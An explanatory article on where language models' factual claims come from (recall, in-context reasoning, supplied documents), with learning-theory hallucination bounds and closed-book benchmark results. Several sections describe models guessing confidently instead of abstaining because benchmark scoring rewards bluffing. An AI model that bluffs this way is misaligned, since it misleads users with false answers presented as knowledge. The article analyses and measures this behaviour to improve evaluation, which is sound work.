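# How reliable are language models' factual claims? Recall from training compared with reasoning in context

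## Where a model's factual claims come from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them in place of an encyclopedia or search engine to find out when someone died, what a drug does, or which court decided a case. The answers read smoothly whether or not they are true. How far to rely on a claim depends partly on where the model got it. The model can recall it from training, work it out while answering, or take it from a document someone supplied.

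### Training, weights and context

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. It does this trillions of times. Nobody enters facts into the model, but it can better predict the end of a sentence about Florence Nightingale's death if its weights hold information about her, so it acquires facts as a by-product.

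*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process of building six models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and attributes most of a model's knowledge to pretraining. One of the mid-sized models was trained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, about 10 trillion of which were generated by software. The finished model has about 35 billion weights, stored in a 70-gigabyte file. That is roughly 300 tokens of training text for every byte of the file, so the weights cannot contain a copy of all that text and instead hold something more like a very compressed impression of it.

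As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model in pretraining also sees only examples of fluent language, with no labels separating true statements from false ones. It is trained to predict the text of a careless biography just as it is a careful one. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so it has to retain each one individually.

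Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and rewards. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model in five areas, with an automatic verifier scoring each attempt. One area combined following instructions with abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. The team then merged the copies and finished with a round of training on example answers. Post-training can add some knowledge, but it matters for factual claims largely because it affects whether the model guesses when it has little to go on, and how sure it sounds. The weights stay fixed after post-training, so nothing a user types changes them.

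The context is the text available to a model while it answers. It includes the user's question, any documents or search results, instructions from the company running the service, and what the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use Claude, compares the context to working memory and contrasts it with the training text. Recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for lay users. However, the developer guide warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills.

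Many current models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It takes up room in the context like any other text. OpenAI does not show the raw trace, but developers can request a summary.

### One question, three routes

Was Florence Nightingale still alive when Mother Teresa was born? No, Nightingale died on 13 August 1910, and Mother Teresa was born thirteen days later, on 26 August.

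If a model replies "No" at once, with nothing in the context to support the answer, it is making a recalled claim. It may have learned of the near miss in training, perhaps from a quiz book, or it may have stored two separate dates and combined them without writing out any reasoning.

Or it might write a trace in which it states the dates of Nightingale's death and Mother Teresa's birth, notes that the 13th comes before the 26th, and then answers. This is a reasoned claim. It can be wrong because a date is false or because the model compares the dates incorrectly. A model that retained only the year 1910 for both events can't use those dates to tell which came first.

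Finally, the user might paste in a biography of each woman. The model can then find both dates in the text, and its answer rests on claims read from context. But a biography may be wrong, and the model may pick out the wrong date or answer from memory instead. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

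Earlier models were much better at comparing two dates if they wrote them down first, even when they had already learned both. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people so that they could control exactly what the training text contained. A model could give everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy and still fail to say whether the month was even-numbered, unless it wrote the month first. When models compared two people on an attribute with a hundred possible values, they did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples. Commercial models had the same trouble. In May 2024, GPT-4 still failed on questions like whether Donald Trump was born earlier than Nancy Pelosi, though it could answer them once it had written out the relevant facts.

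That picture is now partly out of date. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that chain recalled facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of those and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which contribute no information, raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning still took place and inflated the scores.

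So a strong model's instant answer may include an inference that nobody can see. Smaller models are still far worse at making such inferences, even when the facts are in the prompt. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested models of up to 8 billion weights on short statements about birth years. The models retrieved a stated year 99% to 100% of the time. When they first had to follow a statement that two people were born in the same year, the best model was right about 50% of the time.

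### How the routes mix

The reasoned answer about Nightingale has two premises, and the model recalled both. Comparing the dates is trivial, so nearly all the risk of error lies in recalling them. If the model misremembers the date of death as 31 August, its answer will be wrong even if its logic is flawless. Most reasoning about the world also starts from recalled facts, so its reliability can't be assessed without assessing the reliability of recall.

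Recall and reasoning in context mix further because each sentence of the reasoning trace becomes context for the next. Once the model has written "31 August", it can use that date as a premise in later steps, just as it would use a date from a supplied document, even though the date began as a doubtful recollection. The model might catch the error later, but this isn't guaranteed.

A reasoning trace can also improve recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using questions such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions, two asking for each end of the fact (in this example,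 the band and the club). The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a trace they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

None of those questions required deduction. Reasoning also helped the models get right far fewer of the facts they had not stored, between 5% and 20%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace mainly helps a model find what is already in its weights. That seems the most likely reading of their numbers, and it means that a long trace can still end in a recalled claim.

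Models can also combine recall with reading. If the user pastes in only Nightingale's biography, the model has to recall Mother Teresa's birthday from training. If the biography was in the training text, the model may also remember some of what it is reading. One worry is that models then recite a remembered answer instead of reasoning from the text. *MemoReason* (2026) tested this by comparing reasoning over real and fictitious information, and found that direct recall of facts is not the main way memory biases recent models. However, *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) measured how much of a model's response the supplied text supports, and found that reasoning models drew on that text the least. It also found that models used the later parts of a document less than the earlier parts. A model can therefore reason properly over the facts it takes from a text while leaving much of the text unused.

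### Why the wording does not reveal the route

A model could produce the sentence "No, she had died thirteen days earlier" by any of the three routes. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when memory and a supplied document agree, the output looks the same whichever one the model used.

Researchers gave nine models Wikipedia passages, some old enough to have been in the training text and some too recent, and compared each model's internal activity with and without the passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this comparison distinguished old passages from new with scores between 0.71 and 0.95, while standard statistical tests on the passages alone scored 0.55 to 0.60. The method detects only whether a passage was probably in a model's training text. It does not establish where a particular answer came from, and it needs access to the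 model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models with public weights where their answers came from. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document in front of it names Paris or is about Canada. Asked next for its source, it reports the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. The report never changed when the researchers removed or swapped the document after the model had answered but before asking about the source. When they transplanted the internal state left over from answering, the report matched the transplanted state every time. So the report depends on something left over from the earlier computation and is more than a fresh guess from the text.

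That is encouraging, but Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model had started with the expected answer and the expected report, and they don't claim that such reports are reliable in general. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The models tracked where an item had come from almost perfectly when given one item at a time, but the pattern changed when the question came after a delay. After corrective feedback, their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

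Similarly, a citation can show that a document supports a claim without showing that the model used the document. *Lost-in-the-Later* defines contextual knowledge as whatever the supplied text entails, so an answer of "Paris" recalled from training counts as contextual if the document agrees. For a reader deciding whether to believe a claim, knowing that a document supports it is usually more useful than knowing whether the model used that document.

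A visible trace also doesn't prove that any reasoning took place. OpenAI's guide again uses the capital of France as its example. The summary of the trace describes the answer as a well-known fact and then discusses how much charm the reply should have, so the fact in the trace is recalled.

### Accuracy, calibration and checkability

The share of questions a model answers correctly doesn't show how often it makes false claims, because a model can also decline to answer. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. Their accuracy was nearly equal, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

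Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and it determines how well the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday and puts its chance of being right at 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated, though almost always wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims certainty is accurate, but its stated confidence doesn't help readers identify the wrong answers. OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that can't process Māori can say so when asked a question in that language.

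The routes differ most clearly in checkability, which is whether a reader can test a claim without taking the model's word for it. A reader can compare a claim read from context with the passage it came from. A bare recalled claim gives the reader nothing to inspect, so they have to find an outside source. A reasoned claim falls in between if the reader can see the steps. For example, a reader can confirm that 13 August comes before 26 August, but can't confirm from the trace alone that Nightingale died on the 13th.

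Checking the steps also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, since an argument can be sound even if the model got the answer another way. And a claim can pass the check and still be false. If the pasted biography gives the wrong date for Nightingale, a model that copies the date will match its source and still be wrong.

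## What learning theory predicts about recalled facts

Learning theory is a branch of mathematics that studies what any procedure can learn from a limited set of examples. It gives a reason to expect language models to make false claims from recall even if their training text contained no errors, and it identifies the kind of fact most at risk. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first posted in 2023) made the original argument. In 2025, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, gave a more general proof and added an argument about why hallucinations survive post-training.

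### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and Vempala call some facts arbitrary, such as whether someone called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If the training text never mentions that lunch, nothing else in it will show whether she ate it. Systematic facts follow from a rule, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 even if it has never seen the two side by side.

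The argument assumes that every statement in the training text is true, that nothing changes after training, and that each document contains at most one fact. Real text is messier, which should only add errors. The argument depends more on two other assumptions. The first is that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, as they do for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second is that, after training, every statement the model hasn't seen is about equally likely to be true, so the model has no way to favour the true ones.

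Alan Turing found a way to estimate from the training text itself how much such a model will not have seen, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of examples whose fact appears exactly once, divided by the total number of examples. It works because, if one example is removed at random, the rest still contain its fact unless that fact appeared only once. The share of single occurrences is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen example states a fact missing from all the others, which is very nearly the chance that the next example will state a fact missing from the training text.

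It is easy to misread this as a claim that models get the single-occurrence facts wrong. In the theory, a model can memorise everything it has seen even once. The single occurrences are only a gauge of how many facts never appeared at all, and the errors come from those. (Real models also fail to recall facts they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found, but the theory leaves that source of error out.)

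### From judging statements to producing them

The remaining step in the proof is to show that a well-trained base model will produce falsehoods about what it hasn't seen. OpenAI's 2025 paper does this by linking the task of producing statements to the task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Mark a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and invalid otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

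error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test marked wrongly) − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a falsehood when it generates text, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration.

A model can err on the test by accepting a falsehood, which it does only if its probability of generating that falsehood is above 1/E. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so the model generates any falsehood it accepts more than twice as often as the test contains it.

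It can also go wrong by rejecting truths. Suppose the truths it rejects make up 15% of the test. Truths fill only half the test, so the rejected ones make up 30% of real text. If the model is calibrated, statements it rates this low will also make up 30% of its own output. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because it contains at most V truths, each with a probability of at most 1/E.

The formula's lower bound can be very close to the actual error rate. For example, a model that has never seen a stranger's birthday and can't abstain might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

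Calibration here means how closely a model's output matches its training source. The model gives some statements a probability above the threshold, and δ is the difference between those statements' share of the output and their share of the source. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down together would be an easy correction that improved the model's predictions. Base models also do well on ordinary measures of calibration.

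Despite what the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper may suggest, a program can avoid hallucinating, and OpenAI agrees. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it would have a large δ, because it would abstain far more often than its training text does. So the theorem applies to base models, and post-training can avoid its conclusion by giving up this kind of calibration. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) even say that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated, by which they mean poorly calibrated to the training text. An assistant that abstains whenever it is unsure can still report confidence that matches its accuracy.

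### The single-occurrence bound in numbers

The 2025 paper combines these ideas for questions with one right answer, where the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. By Turing's estimate, the share of future examples that answer questions new to the model will be about s.

On a new question, nothing the model learned can depend on the right answer. For the purposes of the proof, someone might as well pick the answer at random after training has ended. The model's judgements of validity are then no better than coin flips, so it marks half of that part of the test wrongly, and the factor of 2 in the formula cancels the half. With a probability of at least 99%:

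error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term containing N allows for chance variation in which facts reached the training text. The figures in the table are for s = 20% and perfect calibration.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for bad luck | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (formula gives −70.8%) |
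| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is below zero, so it rules nothing out. It rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. At a billion, the corrections are very small and the usual shorthand is close to right: if 20% of birthday facts appear just once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is also hard to improve on. The paper describes a learner that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses evenly among the candidates for the rest, and abstains at the same rate as in the training text. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most 20.0%.

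The shorthand hides that s is a share of examples, not of people. Suppose ten examples give Einstein's birthday seven times and the birthdays of three strangers once each. Then s is 30%, even though three of the four people appear only once. The error rate is weighted the same way, so it describes users who ask about Einstein as often as the training text mentions him. Users who mostly ask about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

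It is also unclear how large s is in real text. Kalai and Vempala suppose that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once. Published articles, by contrast, appear repeatedly in reference lists, CVs and indexes. But developers work hard to delete duplicates from their training text, which would tend to raise s. The theory is therefore better for ranking kinds of fact by risk than for forecasting a particular model's error rate.

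A subtler weakness of Kalai and Vempala's original version is that it assumes unseen statements would appear equally often in future text, as well as being equally likely to be true. Without the assumption about frequency, one of the correction terms grows with the amount of training text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the bound then guarantees nothing for a large enough corpus. For example, if unseen statements outnumber facts by a million to one, a bound with 99% confidence guarantees nothing after about 10,000 documents.

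Das and Srivastava prove, without the second assumption, that more data would not eventually cure hallucination, a possibility left open above. Their proof depends on innovation, meaning how much of a model's output lies outside its training data. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, however much text it has seen, and making it less calibrated doesn't help by itself. However, they count anything the source of the training text would never state as a hallucination, even a correct deduction. This hardly matters for arbitrary facts, but it matters a lot for reasoned claims, so their result shouldn't be read as a limit on reasoning.

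### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

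The predicted direction was right, but the slope was half what the shorthand suggests. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the single-occurrence share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the model and the data, and they treat the theory as a guide to direction.

They then further trained four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as a birth date, a hometown and an employer. The single-occurrence share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again the models hallucinated less when it was lower.

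In another experiment, Miao and Kearns held the share of facts appearing once at 27.65% and changed calibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination in the smallest T5 model fell by about 40% while miscalibration rose, a trade-off the theory predicts. The theory does not explain the effect of timing in the GPT-2 models, which hallucinated more after late repetition and only 8% to 10% less after repetition at the start.

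This is decent support for the mechanism in small models with neatly structured facts, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a model trained on trillions of tokens. The test is also not very independent of the theory, since the published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

### Repeated facts, arithmetic and reading

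The theory gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in training, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give the example of capital cities, which appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong. The models of 2023 were notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though these also appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those models lacked the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else.

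The same goes for systematic facts. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning trace, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. The paper attributes this to a poor model, meaning one badly suited to the task, because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a trace, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

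Learning theory gives a reason to treat recalled and reasoned claims differently. Writing out steps can correct a mistake about a systematic fact, because the answer follows from the rule and the question, but no number of steps will produce a stranger's birthday that was never in the training text. Reasoning also fails when an answer follows from rules but takes too much computation to reach. OpenAI gives the example of decrypting a message without the key. For claims read from context, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why a model must misreport a document it has been given, since it can check its answer against the text.

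A claim reached by reasoning can still be wrong if the recalled facts it relies on are wrong, and the risk grows with each recalled fact. If a conclusion needs two recalled dates, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, both will be right only 64% of the time.

The line between arbitrary and systematic facts is also less clear than the theory suggests. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others, and under the original assumptions a model would have practically no chance of discovering anything. They add a frontier of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model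 that asserts statements from the frontier should produce about one hallucination for every discovery.

They tested this by training models to propose both chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences, then checking the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. The finding narrows Kalai and Vempala's theory without refuting it, since they had limited it to arbitrary facts and noted that someone who always eats the same lunch is predictable. But it does mean that a claim absent from the training text can still have value, because the model's guess may be good where there is a partial pattern.

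### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer, but OpenAI's second argument is that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly would average 1/365 of a point by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

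"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Under the grading guide for WildBench, the exception, "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Several of the nine test mathematics, programming or scientific reasoning, so the incentive to bluff applies to reasoned claims as much as to recalled ones. It also applies to models with a search tool whenever the search finds nothing.

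A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. That is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

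For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 70% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so the model that is 80% sure should also abstain, because its expected score from answering falls to 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models under similar rules, uses the correct figure.)

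The penalty for errors can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made far more errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits this scoring rule to Chow, who worked decades ago on when a classifier should decline to answer, and notes that the benchmarks AA-Omniscience and FACTS already account for abstention. OpenAI's main addition is to tell the model the penalty in the question, so that it can guess freely on an exam and hold back when the penalty for mistakes is high.

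It is harder to say how much of today's hallucination comes from these incentives. The mathematics shows what a model would do if it maximised its benchmark score. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that developers in effect optimise for those scores when they choose data and training methods. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training regardless of how leaderboards score it, as the K2 Team did.

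Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

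The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident. A threshold can work as intended only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right reasonably well.

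## Tests of what models know without looking anything up

A closed-book question asks a model for a fact without giving it documents or a search tool, so the model has to recall the fact from its weights. Benchmarks of such questions are the most direct evidence of how often recalled claims are right and how often a model guesses when it should abstain. These benchmarks don't measure recall alone, because most current models write a reasoning trace before answering, which can help them recall facts they would otherwise have missed.

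### Writing and grading the questions

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. The question's writer recorded this "gold answer" and a source for it. A second person then answered the question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. To make the test hard, they also required that at least one OpenAI model of the time had got the question wrong.

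A second language model grades the replies, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The grader is given the question, the gold answer and the model's reply, and labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Sugeno" and "It was the Japanese engineer Michio Sugeno" both count as correct.

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a faulty reference answer or some other defect. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. They removed near-duplicates, evened out the mix of topics, resolved conflicts between sources and rewrote the grader's instructions.

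SimpleQA is now of little use for testing models that can look things up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly. Even a perfect model would score only about 97%, because some of the reference answers are wrong. The questions are still hard without search, and o4-mini answered only 24% of them correctly.

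Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a closed-book benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which covers business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. People wrote SimpleQA's questions, but a software agent writes AA-Omniscience's from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and people review them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of questions the agent revised or rejected. One draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because a Python expert would have no reason to know.

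AA-Omniscience adds a fourth label, partially correct. For example, the gold answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, is 24.8. The grader marks "25" as partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that expresses uncertainty without giving a number counts as not attempted. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its labels matched human graders' labels more closely than those of three other models did.

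Before each question, the model also gets an instruction to answer only if it is confident and a warning that abstaining is better than being wrong. This removes one reason to guess, though years of training on tests that reward guessing may still lead the model to do so.

### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Three measures summarise the labels:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

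hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or never answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or declined to answer.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. Those 12 were among the 21 questions it didn't get right, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Excluding partial answers, it gave 91 clear answers per hundred questions, of which 12, or 13%, were wrong.

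The last of these figures matters most to someone reading an answer, and it can differ greatly from the hallucination rate. The table adds three models from the first version of the test, using the accuracy and hallucination figures that Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025. The other columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of clear answers |
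|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49 | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31 | 48% | 5 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22 | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12 | 57% | 67 | 13% |

Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in the 2025 test, yet more than half of its clear answers were wrong. It rarely guessed, but it knew so little that its wrong guesses still outnumbered its correct answers. Fable's hallucination rate is twice as high, at 57%, but its answers are far more likely to be true than Haiku's. The 57% figure does not mean that most of Fable's answers are false.

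Gemini 4 Carbon has the opposite profile. At its medium reasoning setting, its hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists. Its accuracy can be no higher than about 65%, because anything much higher would have put it among the top three net scores, which all belong to versions of Fable 5.2 and go down to 64. At 65% accuracy, it would fail to answer 35 of every 100 questions correctly, including about 1.4 answered wrongly, for a net score just under 64. If its accuracy is between 50% and 65%, then 2% to 4% of its clear answers are wrong.

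So Fable gives at least 14 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about ten more wrong ones. Which model does better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score subtracts one point for each, and Fable scores higher. With a penalty of 3 points, which makes answering worthwhile only when a model is more than 75% sure, Fable's score drops to 43. Carbon would beat that with an accuracy of 50%.

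Artificial Analysis uses a different compromise in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which counts accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination as separate components and gives accuracy twice the weight. On that formula, Carbon would overtake Fable with an accuracy of about 53%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon, at its high setting, had the best AA-Omniscience result of any model when it launched in October. Fable 5.2 came out about two weeks later.

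A low hallucination rate alone is not much of an achievement either. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%. In 2025, its net score of zero would also have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero.

Comparing hallucination rates between models has a subtler problem, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and those questions differ between models. Fable's 21 misses per hundred may include an unusual number of questions for which the training text contains a plausible wrong answer, giving the model good reason for high confidence. Carbon's misses probably include many ordinary gaps in knowledge, which it can recognise more easily. That could explain some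 of the difference between 57% and 4%, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

### What a score on hard questions means

AA-Omniscience has become a better test of the best models partly by getting harder. Jackson and colleagues tried each original question on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was difficult enough. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

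When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, only three models had a net score above zero and the best accuracy was 39%. A year later, the best accuracy is about twice that. The newer set of questions is also harder, which makes the progress more impressive than the change in accuracy alone would be.

It also means that 79% is not the chance that an arbitrary factual claim by Fable is true. Users also ask about capital cities and famous films, and the learning theory covered earlier predicts fewer errors on facts that appear often in the training text. A person who mostly asks about a small town's history could equally see lower accuracy. The figure is more useful for comparing models on this particular set of difficult professional questions than for predicting how they would do elsewhere.

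The model that does best can differ by subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. General ability was also a poor predictor of net score. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that trailed the leaders on most other tests, had a better net score than several stronger models because it guessed less.

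Scores on the Artificial Analysis benchmark do not appear to be inflated by answers leaking into the training text, a common worry with public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, with the public scores slightly lower. If developers had trained heavily on the published questions, the public scores should have been higher.

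Grading errors matter more as scores rise. If 3% of AA-Omniscience's gold answers were faulty, as in SimpleQA, as many as three of Fable's 12 wrong answers per hundred questions could actually be right. Separately, if two of those 12 answers should have been graded as partial, Fable's hallucination rate would drop from 57% to 48% with no change in its accuracy. Such errors would have made less difference to GPT-5, which had 49 wrong answers per hundred.

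### Checking long answers claim by claim

People usually ask chatbots for more than a single name or date, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Labeling the whole answer true or false would tell a reader very little, so researchers usually split it into the smallest statements that can be checked separately. For example, the sentence "Florence Nightingale, born in Florence in 1820, founded a nursing school at St Thomas' Hospital" can be split into four claims: where she was born, when she was born, that she founded a nursing school, and at which hospital. If a model gets only the year wrong, three of the four claims are still counted as correct.

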